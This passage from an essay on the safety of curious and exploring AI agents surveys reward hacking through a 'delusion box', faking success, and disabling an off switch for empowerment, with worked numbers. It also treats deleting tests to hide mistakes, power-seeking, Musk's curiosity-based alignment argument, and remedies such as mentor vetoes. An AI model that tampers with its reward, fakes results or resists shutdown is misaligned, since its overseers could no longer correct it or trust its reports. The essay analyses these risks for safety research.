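An agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs has no such guarantee, and it may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.59, so the agent tries it. If it tries again at step 100 and fails, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the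 agent chooses the action that gives 0.5. It may miss a permanent reward of 1, but the theorem no longer applies to it.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues' solution is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person or a trusted program. Mentee uses its beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy to calculate how much it expects to learn by letting the mentor act for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

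Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can learn only a finite amount, and its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor or any of the three theoretical agents, and it deferred in about 7% of steps.

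The comparison favored Mentee, because its mentor knew where the traps were and the other agents had to find out. The guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration, which is as safe as its mentor. Mentee could still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly believed that the square was safe.

### Choosing only what succeeds

An agent that picks tasks by expected success has less reason to try dangerous actions than one driven by curiosity, but it may leave important work undone, which is its main risk. Suppose an agent succeeds at cleaning data 95% of the time, with a value of 1 per success, and at finding the cause of a rare fault 5% of the time, with a value of 100. Working on the fault has an expected value of 5 and cleaning has 0.95, but the agent always chooses cleaning because it succeeds more often. It never works on the fault, so its estimated chance of success there stays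 at 5%, even if practice would have raised it to 60%. A supervisor who looks only at the success rate will think the agent is excellent. More generally, a model that steers its own exploration also influences what it learns in training.

Experiments offer some support for this concern. Santucci and colleagues' simulated arm neglected hard objects when its reward for easy ones faded too slowly. GRPO can also neglect hard problems, even when the model doesn't choose its tasks. But Claude Mythos Preview tended to choose difficult tasks, so a language model that chooses its own work won't necessarily avoid them.

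### Rewards that are too easy to satisfy

An agent that maximises learned value would work on the fault, but it would also exploit any gap between the reward and what its designers wanted. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The designers want it to explore, but it learns to drive in circles.

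Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured milder versions of this problem. Chen and colleagues' model matched most of UCB's choices without learning when to explore. Elmoznino and colleagues' surprise seeker earned more reward for less useful measurements, and Punjwani and Goldblum's model lost some general knowledge.

In a more extreme case, Ring and Orseau ask what four idealised agents would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

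| What the agent maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Reaching a goal | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions | Replaces its observations with a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge | Avoids using the box consistently |

The reward seeker can choose to use the box without being certain that it exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if rewards would be perfect in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 67% if r is 0.5 and 91% if r is 0.9.

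The goal seeker may need much less evidence, because its reward halves with every step it takes. If actually reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, the agent will try the box once it assigns a probability above 1 in 128 to the box existing. An agent that chooses goals by expected success could have a similar incentive to fake success if it can influence the test.

A reward seeker with a delusion box gets a perfect score as long as its program stays intact. Ring and Orseau argue that it would therefore behave just like an agent that aims only to survive. They show this for a special case in which the only possible replacement program always sets the reward to zero. These arguments concern agents with unlimited computing power, and the 2025 and 2026 experiments support only the weaker claim that agents exploit imperfect rewards.

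### From control to power

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, warn that reinforcement learning gives agents an incentive to gain power so that they can interfere with how they receive their reward. An empowerment seeker seems to have a more direct incentive to gain power, because it is rewarded for control itself.

Suppose an agent can reliably bring about any of 16 outcomes at each step, which gives it 4 bits of empowerment, and people permanently shut it down with a probability of 1% per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected total is about 201 bits, compared with 400 if it disabled the off switch. An agent that earned game points at a steady rate would gain by the same proportion, so the incentive to disable the switch isn't specific to empowerment. But an agent with an ordinary task may have no use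 for more control once the task is done, whereas an empowerment seeker always gains another bit by doubling the number of outcomes it can bring about.

In experiments, agents that seek empowerment have mostly been passive, but their passivity depended on how little they knew about their environment. With a correct model of the maze, Gruaz and colleagues' agents moved to the room with the most exits. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, DreamerV3 agents that sought empowerment kept several routes open in predictable grids by staying away from walls and lava. When objects moved at random, the agents roamed continuously to keep some influence over what happened.

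These results suggest that empowerment seekers keep their options open as their models improve. None of the grids contained a person who could limit the agent's options, so the claim that such agents would try to overpower people remains untested. The agents' passivity so far is weak evidence against that claim, since a more capable agent would probably have a better model.

### What a pure knowledge seeker would pursue

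Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker comes from Laurent Orseau's earlier paper *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, which describes an agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. The agent starts with a large set of possible worlds and seeks observations that rule out as many of them as possible. Faked observations don't help, because they contain no information about the world beyond the delusion box.

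This argument holds only if the box can't produce truly random observations, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out. If it could, the agent might use it as a private noisy TV. The original agent seeks surprise. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this amounts to seeking information only if the world has no randomness. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) therefore designed a version that maximises information gain, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. It learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take.

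Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids inescapable traps, but a simple example suggests that this protection might end. Suppose a lever would reveal one bit of information and then cut off all further observations, while safe exploration would reveal five bits over time. The agent explores first because pulling the lever would prevent it from learning those five bits. Once it has learned them, the lever offers the only information left, so an agent that seeks only information pulls it.

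The reward also doesn't account for harm done while learning. Suppose an agent thinks the most a bridge can hold is equally likely to be 10 tonnes or 20. It can read the engineer's plans or load the bridge with 15 tonnes and see whether it collapses. Both actions give it one bit of information, so it has no reason to prefer the plans unless a collapse would hinder later learning.

### Would a curious AI protect people?

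Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that curiosity could make a very powerful AI safe. At the launch of his company xAI, he said that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He wanted to make an AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible rather than program in a moral code, which would raise the question of whose morality to use.

Musk made the case again in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and in another interview that aired in October. According to Huxiu's Chinese version of the October interview, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he expects a superintelligence to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, observing from a distance without ruling them.

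This argument is partly sound, because an agent that seeks information has a reason not to destroy a source it is still learning from. Musk told Patel that eliminating humanity would free up resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, while the AI would lose the chance to see how people develop.

Interesting actions can be unsafe. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually goes badly for the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest, or learn what it wanted to know and lose interest in humans.

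Information gain and learning progress both decrease as an agent masters a subject, and surprise is highest for random noise. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI with the wrong definition of curiosity might replace people with noise.

An information seeker might also need only a small sample of humanity. If it wants to know a single average, such as people's typical reaction time, the nth observation adds about 1/(2n) nats, as with the coin flips, so the total grows logarithmically. The first million people would provide about 6.9 nats and all 8 billion about 11.4, so one person in 8,000 would supply 60% of the information. An AI interested in every individual life would lose far more information by harming anyone. The claim therefore depends on what kind of curiosity engineers manage to build.

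Patel asked why people would be more interesting than whatever an AI could make from the same atoms. Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would be dull. Patel then suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot and leave people on Earth, and Musk answered that people wouldn't control something vastly more intelligent anyway. In this version of the claim, people would survive but not be in control. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk doesn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

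Engineers would also have to make the AI curious in the intended way. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* argues that this is about as hard as giving it good values, so relying on curiosity doesn't avoid that difficulty. Many different goals could produce the curious-looking behaviour that trainers reward. Astral Codex Ten's example is an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It might explore jungles and icy moons during training, then destroy the solar system once it was powerful enough, because it could be certain about the contents of empty space.

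Patel raised a similar concern about current training methods. A model can earn its reward by deleting the test that would have exposed its mistake, and such tricks may become harder to detect as models improve. Musk replied that reality is the best test because an AI can't fool physics. Patel pointed out that an AI could understand physics perfectly and still deceive people about what it had done. Musk's more practical answer was to build tools that trace errors and attempted deception inside the network. He said his approach offers only probabilities, but that trying is better than not trying.

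Astral Codex Ten recommends working on obedience first. People could tell an obedient AI to be curious and then tell it to stop, whereas an AI that cared only about curiosity would have no reason to listen. One risk is that an obedient AI may obey the wrong person, but working on obedience first answers Musk's claim that trying curiosity is better than trying nothing.

### Remedies and their costs

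The simplest way to prevent irreversible harm is to limit what an agent can do. Cohen and colleagues list earlier proposals that allow only actions from which the agent can probably return, or that probably lead to states like those it has already seen. Such limits must cover total risk as well as the risk of each action. A rule that required a 95% chance of a safe return would allow an icy crossing with a 2% risk of death, although 50 such crossings would probably kill the agent. To keep the total risk below 5%, the risk of each crossing would have to be about 0.1% or less. An inexperienced agent may not be able to estimate such small risks, so someone else has to set the limits.

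Agents can also explore in a simulator or another environment where people can undo the damage. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents try to make sure that a child's mistake may break an arm but not a neck. But the agent may learn that mistakes don't matter much. Burda and colleagues' Atari agents explored more widely when dying carried little penalty, and that habit would be dangerous in a real machine. A test environment therefore needs lasting penalties for mistakes that would be permanent elsewhere, even if its operators can reset it.

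A third approach is to make the agent cautious about what it doesn't understand. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that considers a range of plausible world models and judges each action by the worst result that any of them predicts. Suppose an agent could type in its own reward. It thinks there is an 80% chance that this would earn a perfect score of 1, and a 20% chance that it would earn only 0.1 because the operators' satisfaction is all that counts. Honest work would earn 0.7 either way. An agent that maximizes expected reward would value cheating at 0.82 and choose it. A pessimistic agent that considered both possibilities would value cheating at 0.1 and do the work.

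The protection fails if the agent leaves the less likely model out of its calculation. If the agent considers too many unlikely models, almost anything unfamiliar will look dangerous. It may then reject good options without trying them, much as a greedy agent does after early bad luck.

Human approval can help with such cases. An agent might ask for help when nothing it has seen resembles its current state, or when it expects a high chance of a very low reward. If people can recognise dangerous actions, Cohen and colleagues think vetoing them as they arise is better than their own method, because the agent otherwise works undisturbed. But in complex environments, they expect a mentor to avoid some dangerous sequences of actions because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, even without recognising the danger. An agent that explores only through the mentor's actions would then be safer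 than one that proposes its own experiments and waits for approval.

Kosoy goes further with an agent that never takes an action in a state unless it has seen the mentor take that action there. Its total losses stay finite in simple environments, as long as the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. Unlike Mentee, it can never discover an action that the mentor wouldn't try.
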